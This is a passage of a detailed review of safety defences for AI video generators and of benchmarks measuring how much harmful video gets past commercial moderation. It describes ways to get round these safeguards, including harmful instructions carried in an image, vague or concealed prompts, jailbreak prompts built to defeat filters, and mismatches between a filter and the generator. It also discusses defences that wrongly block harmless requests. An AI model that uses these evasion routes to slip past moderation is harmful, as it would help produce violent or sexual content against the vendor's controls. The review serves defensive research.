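The module's main weakness is that it acts only on a prediction. If the language model predicts that the men will calm down and the generator makes them fight, TrajShield will miss the fight because it doesn't check the video. Zou and colleagues suggest combining it with moderation of the finished clip, and warn that three stages may be too few for long or complicated videos. In a 15-second clip, which Google's newest Omni model can make, a single middle stage has to represent a lot of action.

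### Instructions that arrive in an image

Some generators follow marks that users draw on a starting image. An arrow beside a parked car, for example, can indicate which way the car should drive. A harmful instruction can therefore be in the image while the text prompt looks harmless. Neither T2VShield's rewriting nor TrajShield's prediction covers the image, although T2VShield might still catch the resulting clip.

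In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a module for this problem. They chose 42 examples of harmful image instructions and stored each with a short explanation of why it leads to a harmful video. The module computes embeddings of each request's image and text, retrieves the most similar examples, and puts a warning before the user's prompt, which is left unchanged. The warning contains the retrieved explanations and a note that marks on an image are usually harmless but can direct a video towards harm. It also includes instructions for the model to refuse if the image and text together imply a harmful action, and to carry out ordinary edits as usual.

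VPA-Guard sends its warning to the video generator itself, so it needs no access to the generator's internals. But the generator must be able to understand the warning, apply it to an image and refuse, so VPA-Guard depends on the generator more than it appears to. In T2VShield and TrajShield, by contrast, a separate language model does the reasoning, and the business running the module can choose that model.

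The basic diffusion model described at the start may be unable to obey the warning. It would treat the warning as part of the description, which would then include an unwanted list of violent examples. Sun and colleagues rely on the generator's ability to follow the warning, citing earlier research on reasoning in video models. They tested the module through the vendors' interfaces on Kling 2.6, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Wan 2.7, a closed model in a family that also includes open ones. A commercial service may pass prompts through a language model before they reach the generator, as Sora did, and that language model could be the part that interprets the warning.

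The warning may also set off the vendor's text filter, since it mentions violence, self-harm and sexual content. If that were the whole explanation, the module would block nearly everything, because harmless requests get the same kind of warning. But the generators refused only about 13% of the harmless test requests with VPA-Guard on. Something in these services seems to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, but outsiders can't tell which component does this or whether the next update will remove it.

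VPA-Guard could avoid this uncertainty by giving the same cases and question to a separate model that understands images, which could refuse the request before it reached the generator. The module would then work even with a generator that can't refuse anything.

Another weakness is that the warning may not fit. Sun and colleagues limit the combined prompt to about 1,800 characters and include as many examples as will fit. If there isn't room for even one, the module sends the user's prompt with no warning. Refusing the request, or at least keeping a short general warning, would be a safer default.

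The module also updates itself. When someone or something flags a finished video as unsafe, a model that can read images and text works out why the warning failed and adds the case to the store. This should help with new kinds of harmful instruction, but only after at least one has succeeded and been noticed. Failures are hard to spot. Sun and colleagues found that their automated judge's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.81 to 0.95 for images and prompts, but only 0.55 for finished videos. The module can't learn from harmful videos that a judge misses, and it would add bad examples to the store if a judge flagged harmless ones.

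Sun and colleagues chose the 42 starting cases to cover every format and type of harm in their own benchmark, so their tests measure how well the module recognises familiar kinds of instruction more than how well it copes with unfamiliar ones. Even with that advantage, the module reduced the attack success rate for marks that direct the camera by only about 7% on average in relative terms, compared with about 61% for symbols such as emojis. This may be because a camera instruction looks much the same whether or not what it brings into view is harmful.

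*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines external modules with changes inside the generator to handle requests that contain both an image and text. A separate detector compares the two inputs with 200 unsafe concepts, such as shooting or self-harm. If the risk is high enough, a second model edits the starting image, and ConceptGuard removes the unsafe concepts from the prompt's embeddings during the early steps of generation. A business could run the detector and the image editor with any generator, but changing the embeddings requires access to the generator's internals. Ma and colleagues used a modified version of CogVideoX for this.

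The internal part made a large difference. In a test, 100 unsafe requests led to 10 harmful videos with the full system and 62 with image editing alone. A business using a closed generator could still refuse the requests that the detector flags. The detector was right 96% of the time on requests adapted from T2VSafetyBench.

### When the module and the generator understand a prompt differently

A more basic objection to all these modules is that they judge a prompt with a different model from the one that generates the video. The two models learned from different data and represent words differently, so they may not interpret a prompt the same way. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports this "Filter-Generator Discrepancy" in image systems, where a filter can classify a prompt as harmless while the generator still picks up its harmful meaning.

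The danger of a prompt also depends on how capable the generator is. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that newer image generators built on multimodal language models made more unsafe images than diffusion models did, partly because they could follow complicated prompts that the diffusion models turned into garbled pictures. An automated moderation service classed 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. Video generators may well become more dangerous in the same way as they improve; Open-Sora-Plan's public figures, for example, were unrecognisable. If a module misses a complicated prompt, it does no harm as long as the generator can't follow the prompt either, but the same mistake could let a harmful video through after the generator is upgraded.

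TrajShield is especially prone to this problem because it has to predict what the generator will add, and it doesn't know how a particular generator tends to continue a scene. It therefore makes the same prediction for all of them. One generator might show the men in the car park shouting for the whole clip, while another starts a fight within two seconds. TrajShield would either rewrite the prompt unnecessarily for the first or fail to prevent the fight in the second.

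Rewriting offers some protection that a simple filter doesn't. When a filter approves a prompt, the generator receives the user's exact words, including any that the filter misinterpreted. T2VShield sends a sentence written by its own language model. If that model replaces strange wording with plain language, the generator never receives the wording that the two models might interpret differently. TrajShield gives less of this protection because it doesn't change prompts it classifies as safe, and it copies the scene from the ones it rewrites. VPA-Guard always passes on the user's words.

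A commercial service can undo some of the module's work if the vendor's own language model expands or rewrites prompts before they reach the generator. For example, if the module writes a prompt about two men glaring at each other, the vendor's model could make the scene more dramatic.

Output checks examine the generated video, so they don't depend on predicting how the generator will interpret a prompt. They can still misjudge a video. This is a good reason to prefer a design like T2VShield's, which checks both the prompt and the video, over one that handles only the prompt.

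The objection also applies to vendors. OpenAI's prompt checks for Sora were separate models from the generator too, and they could have misinterpreted a prompt in the same way. But a vendor can find these errors more easily. It can run huge numbers of prompts through its filter and its generator, look for approved prompts that produced harmful videos, and retrain the filter on them before releasing a new model. The operator of an external module has to pay for each test video, can't always tell whether the module or the vendor's filter stopped a request, and may not learn that the generator has changed until the results change.

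## The case for defences inside the model, and the limits architecture sets

A vendor that finds such errors can retrain its filters, and it can also inspect or change the generator itself. An external module has to predict the video from the prompt or wait for the finished clip. The generator builds the clip over dozens of steps, and its internal activity at each step can show what the clip will contain even when the prompt doesn't. The vendor can then stop or redirect the generation before it finishes.

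### Recognising a clip before it is finished

Latent Variable Defense, the method Pang and colleagues built to stop unsafe runs early, uses this most directly. At every step the generator holds a noisy clip x_t and predicts the noise in it. Rearranging the formula for adding noise turns these into an estimate of the finished clip:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. Early estimates are blurred, but the outlines are often clear enough for a classifier. Pang and colleagues trained one classifier for each of 50 steps and each of five kinds of unsafe video, which makes 250 per generator. The classifiers vote, and the defence stops the run if enough of them flag the clip.

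The defence was right 99% of the time on MagicTime, 92% on AnimateDiff and 91% on VideoCrafter, all open models, when it used the first 20 steps and required 60% of the votes. Half of the test clips were harmless, and the defence wrongly stopped 2%, 12% and 13% of these on the three models respectively. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests to VideoCrafter produced unsafe clips, the defence would catch about nine of them and stop about 129 harmless ones.

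The tenfold saving in computing time also isn't available at these accuracies. It requires a decision after five of the 50 steps, when accuracy was 91% on MagicTime and AnimateDiff and 84% on VideoCrafter. Waiting for 20 steps saves at most 60% of the denoising.

Still, checking inside the model seems to help. When Pang and colleagues applied the same type of classifier to finished MagicTime clips, it caught 98% of the unsafe ones but passed only 56% of the harmless ones. Part of the advantage of checking inside the model may come from using many votes rather than one, which would help with finished clips too.

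The defence also does not use the prompt, so it can handle requests that include a starting image. Without retraining, the classifiers caught 97% of the unsafe clips that VideoCrafter made from images and 87% of AnimateDiff's.

### Damping unusual attention

Latent Variable Defense can only stop a clip, while *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) is designed to steer the generator towards a safe one. It acts on cross-attention, where the words of the prompt influence the picture. Siyuan Liang led both this work and T2VShield.

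In a comparison of 128 harmful prompts with 128 clean ones, the two groups produced different patterns of cross-attention, and the gap widened as denoising went on, especially in the deeper layers. Because the harmful content is already in the picture by the last steps, SafeCA acts during the first 60 steps, in the 16 layers where the groups differ most.

To establish what is normal, Liang, Qiu and colleagues ran clean prompts through the generator and recorded the average attention at each of these points, how much it varied, and the main directions in which it varied. About 64 prompts were enough. When a user's prompt arrives, SafeCA compares its attention with this record and multiplies each word's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1. The most important part of the factor is

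exp(−0.7 × excess)

where the excess is how far the word's attention lies above a threshold, in standard deviations of the clean record. A word one standard deviation over the threshold keeps about half of its influence, and a word two over keeps about a quarter. A second part of the factor holds attention close to its normal average. The third reduces it by up to 5% if the overall pattern departs from the clean one.

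On 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, the damping alone cut the attack success rate from 54.3% to 34.7%. Adding the second part cut it to 27.8%, and adding the third cut it to 23.9%. SafeCA added only about 0.1 seconds per video.

But SafeCA measures how unusual the attention is, not how harmful the clip will be. Its second part starts to reduce a word's influence when its attention is just 0.2 standard deviations above average. If normal attention follows a bell curve, about 42% of ordinary values exceed that limit, so SafeCA must also alter many harmless clips. On harmless prompts, clips made with and without SafeCA had a structural similarity of only 0.34, where 1 means identical. The clips made with SafeCA didn't flicker more, and a comparison of overall visual content found little difference, so most users might not mind the changes, though the chef from the earlier example would probably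 object to a missing knife.

SafeCA could also miss a harmful clip generated from an ordinary prompt. In the car park example, nothing in the prompt is unusual, so the cross-attention may look normal while the generator adds the fight. Liang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may not cover complex harms that are only implied and develop over a longer stretch of video. Latent Variable Defense has a better chance of catching the fight because the punches should become visible in its estimates of the clip.

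### Removing a concept

Other internal defences start with a list of things the generator shouldn't depict. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) filters the prompt after the text encoder has turned it into embeddings. The embeddings of the unwanted terms define a set of directions, called a subspace. SAFREE leaves out each word of the prompt in turn, averages the embeddings of the rest, and measures how far that average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a word increases the distance by more than 1% compared with leaving out the others, it treats the word as a trigger.

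SAFREE then subtracts the unwanted directions from the trigger word's embedding and keeps the result within the range of meanings in the rest of the prompt. Ideally, the chef's "knife" would lose any association with stabbing and remain a kitchen tool. SAFREE uses the filtered embeddings for only some of the denoising steps, and for more of them when the filtering has changed the prompt more. With the published settings, this comes to between five and nine steps. It also weakens related features in the partly formed picture.

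Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, adjust trigger words in a similar way but intervene more strongly during denoising. Many diffusion models predict the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt closely. VideoEraser adds a third prediction, for the unwanted concept, and pushes the clip away from it:

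noise = N + w[(P − N) − μ(C − N)]

Here N is the prediction with no prompt, P is the one with the adjusted prompt, and C is the one for the unwanted concept. The numbers w and μ set the strength of each push. VideoEraser increases μ as denoising proceeds, to avoid disrupting the scene's composition in the early steps.

Xu and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together by trying to stop AnimateDiff from generating garbage trucks. In the original clips, an image classifier gave the truck an average probability of 73.9%. Adjusting the words reduced this to 48.4%, steering the noise reduced it to 11.9%, and doing both reduced it to 3.9%. This is good evidence for intervening during denoising rather than only changing the text. However, AnimateDiff also became worse at generating other objects, whose average score fell from 73.6% to 58.7%.

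Broader harms were harder to remove. Across violence, terrorism, racism, pornography and animal abuse, the average harm score of AnimateDiff's clips fell from 72.9% to 48.9% with SAFREE and to 37.9% with VideoEraser. Violence has no single recognisable shape, as a garbage truck does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VideoEraser works better on concrete concepts, such as a particular celebrity, than on abstract ones such as nudity.

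### What a change of architecture affects

All of these methods depend on how the generator is built, including which text encoder it uses. AnimateDiff inherits CLIP from the image generator Stable Diffusion, while CogVideoX and Open-Sora use T5. Encoders arrange meanings differently, so a threshold that works with one may flag too much or too little with another. Even on a single model, VideoEraser is sensitive to its threshold. When Xu and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.1%, the average score for unrelated objects fell from 58.7% to 18.3%.

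Generators also differ in their backbone, the large network that removes the noise. AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter use a U-Net, which shrinks the picture and then enlarges it. Newer models generally use a transformer, sometimes with separate cross-attention layers for the prompt, but CogVideoX processes words and video patches together in the same attention layers. SafeCA, as Liang, Qiu and colleagues describe it, acts on separate cross-attention layers, so anyone using it on CogVideoX would have to pick out the part of the shared attention that links the video to the words.

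Even within transformers, the best place to intervene varies. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) presents CLEAR, a method that learns how deep in the network to intervene while it learns how to remove the concept. CLEAR removed sensitive concepts from versions of Wan and CogVideoX without reducing visual quality.

Latent Variable Defense needs usable estimates of the video at intermediate steps, and generators also differ in how early they produce them. Pang and colleagues found that VideoCrafter's early steps didn't yet show recognisable objects, which explains the defence's lower accuracy on that model after five steps. A generator that finishes in a handful of steps would leave little time to stop an unsafe video.

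All three generators that Pang and colleagues used build on Stable Diffusion, so their results provide little evidence about newer designs. They also didn't test one generator's classifiers on another. Training each classifier takes less than ten minutes, so a full set of 250 would take up to about 42 hours. SafeCA's record of normal attention should be much quicker to replace, since it needs only a few dozen clean prompts.

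Liang, Qiu and colleagues tested several defences on Open-Sora and on "CogVideo", for which they cite the paper on CogVideoX. The relative reductions are in brackets:

| Defence | Open-Sora | CogVideo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 62.1% |
| SAFREE | 38.2% (27%) | 36.5% (41%) |
| VideoEraser | 41.6% (21%) | 31.1% (50%) |
| SafeCA | 23.4% (55%) | 27.6% (56%) |

VideoEraser removed half of the harmful results on CogVideo but only about a fifth on Open-Sora. Xu and colleagues had already found that it worked well on CogVideoX, where it cut the average score for chain saws from 64.0% to 0.1% and for French horns from 69.5% to 0.5%, but they didn't test Open-Sora. Good results on one transformer were therefore a poor guide to how VideoEraser would do on another.

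SafeCA did about equally well on CogVideo and Open-Sora. (The reduction of "about 20%" that Liang, Qiu and colleagues advertise is relative to the rates they measured with T2VShield, not to the rates with no defence.) But the automated scores may overstate its performance on CogVideo. Human raters there judged 33.4% of the attempts harmful with SafeCA, compared with 32.2% with SAFREE and 29.1% with VideoEraser. These differences are small enough to be chance if the test used the same 280 prompts, but they leave no clear winner on CogVideo. On Open-Sora, the human raters agreed with the automated scores that SafeCA was best.

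### Two opposite results for SAFREE

The reductions for SAFREE in this table conflict with the earlier T2VShield tests, where Liang and colleagues found that SAFREE had almost no effect. On CogVideoX, the attack success rate was 55.6% without SAFREE and 55.3% with it. On the more openly worded SafeWatch prompts, the rate fell only from 47.8% to 45.1%. They gave no result for Open-Sora, arguing that SAFREE was hard to apply there because access to the model's intermediate representations is limited.

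That argument is weak because Open-Sora is an open model, so anyone can alter its code to read or change those representations. Liang, Qiu and colleagues later reported results for SAFREE on Open-Sora. Adapting SAFREE may still take a lot of engineering, since it has to connect to both the text encoder and the denoising network.

The CogVideoX result is harder to explain. Yoon and colleagues reported that SAFREE worked on CogVideoX, and Xu and colleagues found a clear benefit on AnimateDiff. SAFREE may have hardly ever taken effect in the T2VShield tests. Leaving one word out of a 100-word prompt shifts the average embedding by roughly 1%, so long prompts might rarely cross SAFREE's threshold.

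The effect on harmless prompts fits this explanation. Liang and colleagues measured how far the clips were from real footage and got 474.6 both with and without SAFREE, but in the SafeCA tests SAFREE changed harmless clips drastically, with a structural similarity of 0.19 to the originals. The two teams may therefore have used different settings or lists of unwanted terms. However, both papers report about 545 seconds per video for SAFREE despite naming different graphics cards, so the later team may have reused an earlier measurement.

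SAFREE probably reduces harmful output when set up properly, since three of the four teams found that it did. How much it helps on CogVideoX is uncertain. Anyone who installs it should check that it changes the embeddings, because a filter that does nothing is easy to mistake for one that preserves quality.

### Retraining the generator

A developer can also change the weights so that the generator can no longer depict certain things. Liang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both using 300 harmful prompts and, to preserve normal behaviour, 300 ordinary prompts with matching videos.

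In adversarial training, the generator learns to answer harmful prompts with a warning clip that reads "This is an unsafe video." The training includes altered versions of the harmful prompts, so that the generator doesn't learn to recognise only the original wording. Unlearning instead uses harmful clips and trains the generator to get them wrong. It minimises

error on ordinary clips − error on harmful clips

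so the generator improves its score by reproducing ordinary clips well and harmful ones badly.

| Training | CogVideoX: attack success rate | CogVideoX: distance from real footage | Open-Sora: attack success rate | Open-Sora: distance from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 474.6 | 52.9% | 639.1 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 1,268.0 | 34.3% | 747.1 |
| Unlearning | 0.1% | 1,469.5 | 45.2% | 919.4 |

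On CogVideoX, both methods eliminated nearly all harmful videos but badly damaged the generator. On harmless prompts, the distance from real footage roughly tripled, and the score for how well the clips matched the prompts fell by about half, from 0.299 to 0.145 with adversarial training and 0.157 with unlearning. A generator that follows prompts poorly will also produce fewer of the harmful videos it is asked for, so part of the apparent safety may be a general failure to follow prompts.

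The unlearning formula makes this kind of damage likely. The error on harmful clips has no upper limit, so the generator can keep improving its score by making those clips worse, even after they are unrecognisable. Harmful and harmless clips share people, rooms and movement, so the damage can easily spread to the harmless ones.

The test prompts may also have been too similar to the training prompts. Liang and colleagues drew 280 of their harmful training prompts at random from T2VSafetyBench, and the test used 280 prompts from the same benchmark. They don't say whether the two sets overlap. Two independent random samples of 280 from the full 5,151 prompts would share about 15. If both samples came only from the 752 prompts that jailbreak methods produced, they would share about 104, more than a third of the test. Even with no overlap, the test prompts would resemble the training prompts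 more than real users' requests do.

The SafeWatch prompts provide a partial check because they come from a different source. On CogVideoX, the rate for these prompts fell from 47.8% to 5.0% with adversarial training and to zero with unlearning, so the improvement wasn't merely a result of memorising the test. But a damaged generator would also do well on these prompts.

The same methods achieved much less on Open-Sora, where adversarial training gave a relative reduction of 35% and unlearning gave 15%. The source of the harmful training clips could partly explain the weaker result for unlearning. CogVideoX made those clips, so it learned to avoid its own output, while Open-Sora learned to avoid another model's output and could perhaps still make its own version of the same scenes. The source of the clips can't explain the weaker result for adversarial training, which used the same kind of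 warning clip as its target on both models.

A simpler explanation is that the training changed Open-Sora less. The distance between its videos and real footage rose by only 17% with adversarial training and 44% with unlearning, far less than for CogVideoX. Stronger training might have made Open-Sora safer, but it might also have ruined its videos. Liang and colleagues would have needed to try several training strengths on each model to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training settings.

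In the SafeWatch results for Open-Sora, unlearning reduced the rate from 49.2% to 31.4%, while adversarial training reduced it to 38.8%. The difference could be chance, since the test used only 50 prompts. Neither method worked nearly as well as it did on CogVideoX.

### Why only the vendor can install these defences

A company using Kling or Veo can't install any of these methods, because the vendor's interface gives no access to the generator's internals. Retraining requires the weights, and SAFREE has to replace embeddings after the text encoder produces them. VideoEraser needs an extra noise prediction at every step, and SafeCA must read and rescale attention inside the network. Latent Variable Defense doesn't change the generator, but it still needs the intermediate results and a way to stop the run.

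The vendor has all of this access. It could also avoid some of the problems researchers face in making one defence work on many generators, because it knows its own architecture, can choose layers and thresholds to suit it, and can recalibrate the defence before releasing a new version. It could run Latent Variable Defense alongside its existing checks on prompts and finished clips, and save computing time on the requests the defence stops.

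An internal defence should also be more secure when the vendor runs the model. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method for removing concepts from three video models resisted attempts to recover those concepts "when the protected pipeline remains intact." Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the protection, but customers of a closed model can't, because the vendor runs the whole system. Researchers can test internal defences most easily on open models, which are also where users can most easily remove them.

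There is very little direct evidence from commercial generators. Liang, Qiu and colleagues name Sora, Kling and Luma in their experimental set-up, but the only commercial result they present is one example from Sora. In that example, SafeCA traced unusual attention to particular words in a prompt for a beach scene. Sora produced an acceptable clip from a rewritten prompt that left out the suggestive details.

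In this example, SafeCA worked as an external module. It couldn't read or change Sora's attention, so it could only change the prompt. The method has to find the suspicious words with another generator whose internals are accessible, and that generator may not react to the prompt as Sora would. The same mismatch affects T2VShield and TrajShield. One successful rewrite can't show how often the approach works, and it doesn't test the attention damping that produced SafeCA's results on open models.

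## How much harmful video passes commercial moderation, and why studies disagree

The value of any added defence depends on how much harmful video the vendor's own moderation lets through. Zou and colleagues measured this before they added TrajShield to anything. They sent their 700 plainly harmful prompts from T2VSafetyBench to six commercial generators. These were the vendor-only rates, overall and in four of the categories:

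| Generator | All categories | Pornography | Violence | Public figures | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 12% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 68% | 80% | 22% | 26% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 88% | 86% | 24% | 36% |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 80% | 94% | 48% | 30% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 44% | 88% | 84% | 12% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 74% |

The six overall rates average 70.2%. (In the text of their paper, Zou and colleagues attribute the 90.7% to Kling, but both of their tables list it under Sora, and Sora's category rates do average 90.7%.)

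Pass rates differ even more between categories than between generators. Gore got through most often, at 82% to 100%, and copyrighted material least often. Kling's moderation did badly on pornography and well on public figures, while Veo's did the reverse. Every category has the same number of prompts, so the overall rate partly reflects which categories the benchmark's designers chose. It doesn't estimate how often harmful requests succeed in ordinary use, where people ask for some kinds of harm far more than others.

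Zou and colleagues also tested the six generators on 50 descriptions of real harmful clips from SafeWatch, and the rates fell to between 20% and 48%. Seedance and Hailuo had the highest rates, 48% and 44%, so Sora, which had been the worst by 20 points, was at 44% or below. Chance can't explain a drop that large, even with only 50 prompts. Within a single study, using a different set of harmful requests at least halved Sora's rate and changed the order of the vendors.

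### Requests that aren't refused and clips that are harmful

The highest rates come from VVA-Bench, a benchmark Sun and colleagues built to test VPA-Guard. It has 452 cases in which one or more images carry the harmful instruction and the text is deliberately vague. With only the vendors' moderation on, the reported attack success rate was 74.8% for Veo 3.1, 81.2% for Hailuo 2.3, 99.6% for Kling 2.6 and 100% for Wan 2.7.

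These figures seem to count every request the generator didn't refuse as a success, even when the clip was harmless. Sun and colleagues' judge scored each result from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical harm), with 0 for a refusal. In the cases that used camera instructions, the success rate across the four generators was 87.2% and the average score was 1.588. If every success had scored at least 2, the average would have been at least 0.872 × 2 = 1.744, so the judge must have rated some of the successes as safe.

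The same kind of arithmetic limits how many clips could have been seriously harmful. Over the whole benchmark, the success rate averaged 88.9% and the score averaged 2.136. So at most about 62% of the requests can have produced a clip that scored 3 or more, the range for clear policy violations. That could still be a lot of harmful video, but it is well below the headline figures.

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, avoided this confusion by reporting refusals and harmful clips separately. For prompts that asked for something harmful directly, they found:

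| Generator | Requests not refused | Requests that produced harmful clips |
|---|---|---|
| Pika | 95% | 52% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% |
| Amazon's Nova Reel | 19% | 8% |

Luma would look three times as dangerous to someone who counted only refusals. When the prompts concealed their intent, Luma let 92% of them through instead of 58%, yet the share that produced harmful clips fell from 19% to 14%. Potter and colleagues think the generators simply weren't capable enough to turn the less direct prompts into harmful video. (Two of the paper's authors worked for Amazon, whose generator did best.)

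Pika's 52% was also higher than the rates for the four open models in the same test, which ranged from 34% to 46%, even though the open models refused no prompts. A commercial generator with moderation can evidently produce more harmful video than an open model without it, perhaps because the commercial generator follows prompts better.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 392 pairs of a starting image and a text prompt, many of them harmless on their own, and reported average "unsafety" scores rather than success rates. Two older commercial models, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling 1.0, scored 17.1 and 24.7, compared with 31.0 to 44.5 for three open models. But Runway's clips also matched the prompts poorly. On violence, Runway's quality score was 23.2, compared with 54.2 for the open model CogVideoX. Some of Runway's apparent safety may therefore have been a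 failure to animate what the user asked for.

Measuring how much the moderation itself contributes would require running the same generator with and without it, which only the vendor can do.

### The conflict over Kling

Liang and colleagues tested three commercial generators in 2025 and found Kling by far the easiest to misuse, with a rate of 75.5%, compared with 31.3% for Pika and 28.7% for Luma. Another test that year, involving five of the same researchers, also used T2VSafetyBench prompts and a GPT-4 judge, but found that Kling had the lowest rate at 29.3%, followed by Luma at 32.9% and Pika at 47.7%. With prompts optimised to get past the filters, Kling's rate rose to 37.9% but was still the lowest of the three.

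A gap of 46 points is far too large to be sampling error. The automated judge didn't cause it either, since human raters found a similar gap, putting Kling at 74.4% in the first test and 26.7% in the second. Harder prompts in the first test should have raised the rates for all three generators, but Luma's rate hardly differed between the tests and Pika's was lower in the first. The cause is therefore probably specific to Kling.

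The two tests may have used different versions of Kling. Liang and colleagues list the model only as "Kling", and Kuaishou has released many versions. The results may also differ because of how Liang and colleagues counted refusals. Their definition of the attack success rate, taken literally, leaves out refused requests. If Kling refused 61% of the requests and 75.5% of the clips it generated were harmful, harmful clips would amount to about 29.4% of all requests, very close to the other test's 29.3%. This is only arithmetic, and it wouldn't explain why Pika's rate moved in the opposite direction, but a count of Kling's refusals would show whether the explanation is right.

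Later tests of Kling don't settle the matter, because each measured something different. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) belongs in the comparison because it reports results for T2VSafetyBench's prompts as well as for its own method.

| Test | Kling version | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Between Safe Boundaries* | 1 | T2VSafetyBench prompts | 8% (public figures) to 64% (gore) |
| Zou and colleagues | 2.1 | 700 T2VSafetyBench prompts | 51.4% |
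| Zou and colleagues | 2.1 | 50 SafeWatch descriptions | 44% or less |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.6 | 452 instructions in images | 99.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.6 | Small subset, with the harm stated in the text | 10.0% |

The last two rows of the table are for the same version of Kling, so the table is not good evidence that Kling's moderation declined from version 1 to version 2.6. Sun and colleagues took a small subset of their cases, probably 30, and rewrote the text to either describe the harmful action openly or hint at it. Kling let through 10% of the cases with open descriptions and 43.3% of those with hints. Veo 3.1 let through 74.8% of the full benchmark, but on the rewritten subset it let through 6.7% with open descriptions and 23.3% with hints. Both vendors' filters apparently rely heavily on the text, so the rate depends on how much of the harm a tester puts in the text.

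### The larger conflict over Sora

Differences between versions of Kling could explain much of the gap between its results, but the results of two 2026 tests differ just as much for generators with the same version number. Both tests used prompts from T2VSafetyBench.

| Category | Sora 2: Zou and colleagues | Sora 2: *Between Safe Boundaries* | Veo 3.1: Zou and colleagues | Veo 3.1: *Between Safe Boundaries* |
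|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 96% | 4% | 44% | 34% |
| Borderline pornography | 82% | 18% | 66% | 41% |
| Violence | 92% | 34% | 88% | 60% |
| Gore | 100% | 30% | 92% | 55% |
| Disturbing content | 88% | 46% | 88% | 48% |
| Public figures | 92% | 2% | 84% | 5% |

The lower rates for public figures are easier to believe because OpenAI and Google restrict generating them. Sora was also highly restricted in a test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The centre asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too*. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of them, and Grok allowed anything.

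OpenAI's own tests of Sora 2 are also hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' results. Its output checks missed 4.9% of unsafe violent clips. If they had worked equally well on the clips from Zou and colleagues' prompts, the rate for violence would have been at most about 5%, even if the prompt checks had stopped nothing, but Zou and colleagues measured 92%. The 34% in *Between Safe Boundaries* is also far above 5%, so OpenAI's figure probably doesn't carry over to outside tests. The 90.7% for plain requests to Sora looks high too, since *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* reports averages of only 68.6% on Sora 2 to 84.1% on Hailuo for prompts written to defeat the filters.

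The two teams may have reached Sora in different ways. A vendor can moderate its consumer app more strictly than its programming interface, where the business customer is supposed to share the work. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots through their programming interfaces, OpenAI replied that this wasn't the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. Sora could likewise behave differently in the app and the interface, and a test of only one would then not show how much harmful video gets through the other.

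Timing could also matter, because OpenAI changed Sora's restrictions after launch, and results from before and after a change would differ. The choice of prompts within each category probably contributes too, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 96% for pornography. A difference in access or in what the judges counted as harmful seems more likely.

### How far to trust the judges

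Most of these rates depend on an AI model that judges whether a clip is harmful from some of its frames. For finished videos, the scores from Sun and colleagues' judge had a 0.546 correlation with human experts' scores, so they account for only 30% of the variation in the experts' scores. The average error was 0.75 points on the five-point scale, often large enough to confuse "borderline safe" with "moderate harm".

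This weakness barely affects the 99.6% for Kling if that figure counts requests that Kling didn't refuse, because a refusal is easy to recognise. It matters much more for estimates of how many of the clips were harmful. Sun and colleagues recommend checking ambiguous clips by hand and consider the judge reliable mainly for comparisons across the whole benchmark.

Potter and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, did better, agreeing with people 86% of the time. That is probably good enough to distinguish Pika's 52% failure rate from Luma's 19%, but Nova Reel's 8% is less reliable. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless clips, a generator that never makes a harmful one will still appear to fail 5% of the time.

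Zou and colleagues had three people rate each clip and took the majority view. The human and automated rates were almost identical: 70.8% and 70.0% for Pixverse, 69.4% and 70.3% for Veo, and 91.6% and 90.7% for Sora. Totals can match even when the ratings of individual clips differ, because opposite errors cancel out. But a faulty automated judge can't be the main reason for Sora's high rate. If that rate is too high, either the human and automated ratings both used too broad a definition of harm, or the problem lies in the prompts or in how the researchers accessed Sora.

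Some errors would make the published rates too low. Potter and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, saw ten frames per clip, which is enough for most harm but could miss harm that appears briefly or depends on movement. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) tested a model trained to match videos with text and found that shuffling the frames of 168 action clips changed its score by only 0.00004. GPT-4o is a different and more capable kind of model, so this isn't direct evidence against it, but it is a reason to test judges on harm that depends on the order of events.

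A judge that sees only frames also misses speech, and so do T2VShield's output checks. This matters for Veo 3 and Sora 2. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic Hateful and Violent Outputs* notes that both can add dialogue to a video from a single text prompt.

### Harmful by whose rules

A video that a judge calls harmful doesn't necessarily break the vendor's policy. Zou and colleagues' judge looked for the kind of harm named by the benchmark category, and some categories are broad. "Disturbing content" could include an ordinary scene from a horror film, and "political sensitivity" could include satire that a vendor deliberately allows. If the vendor never meant to block such clips, they are evidence of a permissive policy rather than a faulty filter.

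The broad categories don't explain the high averages, though. On pornography, violence and gore alone, the average rates would be 75% for Veo, 79% for Kling and 96% for Sora, all higher than their rates across all categories. Vendors permit some violence, but pornography is a clearer case, and Zou and colleagues' benchmark has a separate category for borderline material. The rates for pornography still ranged from 44% to 96%.

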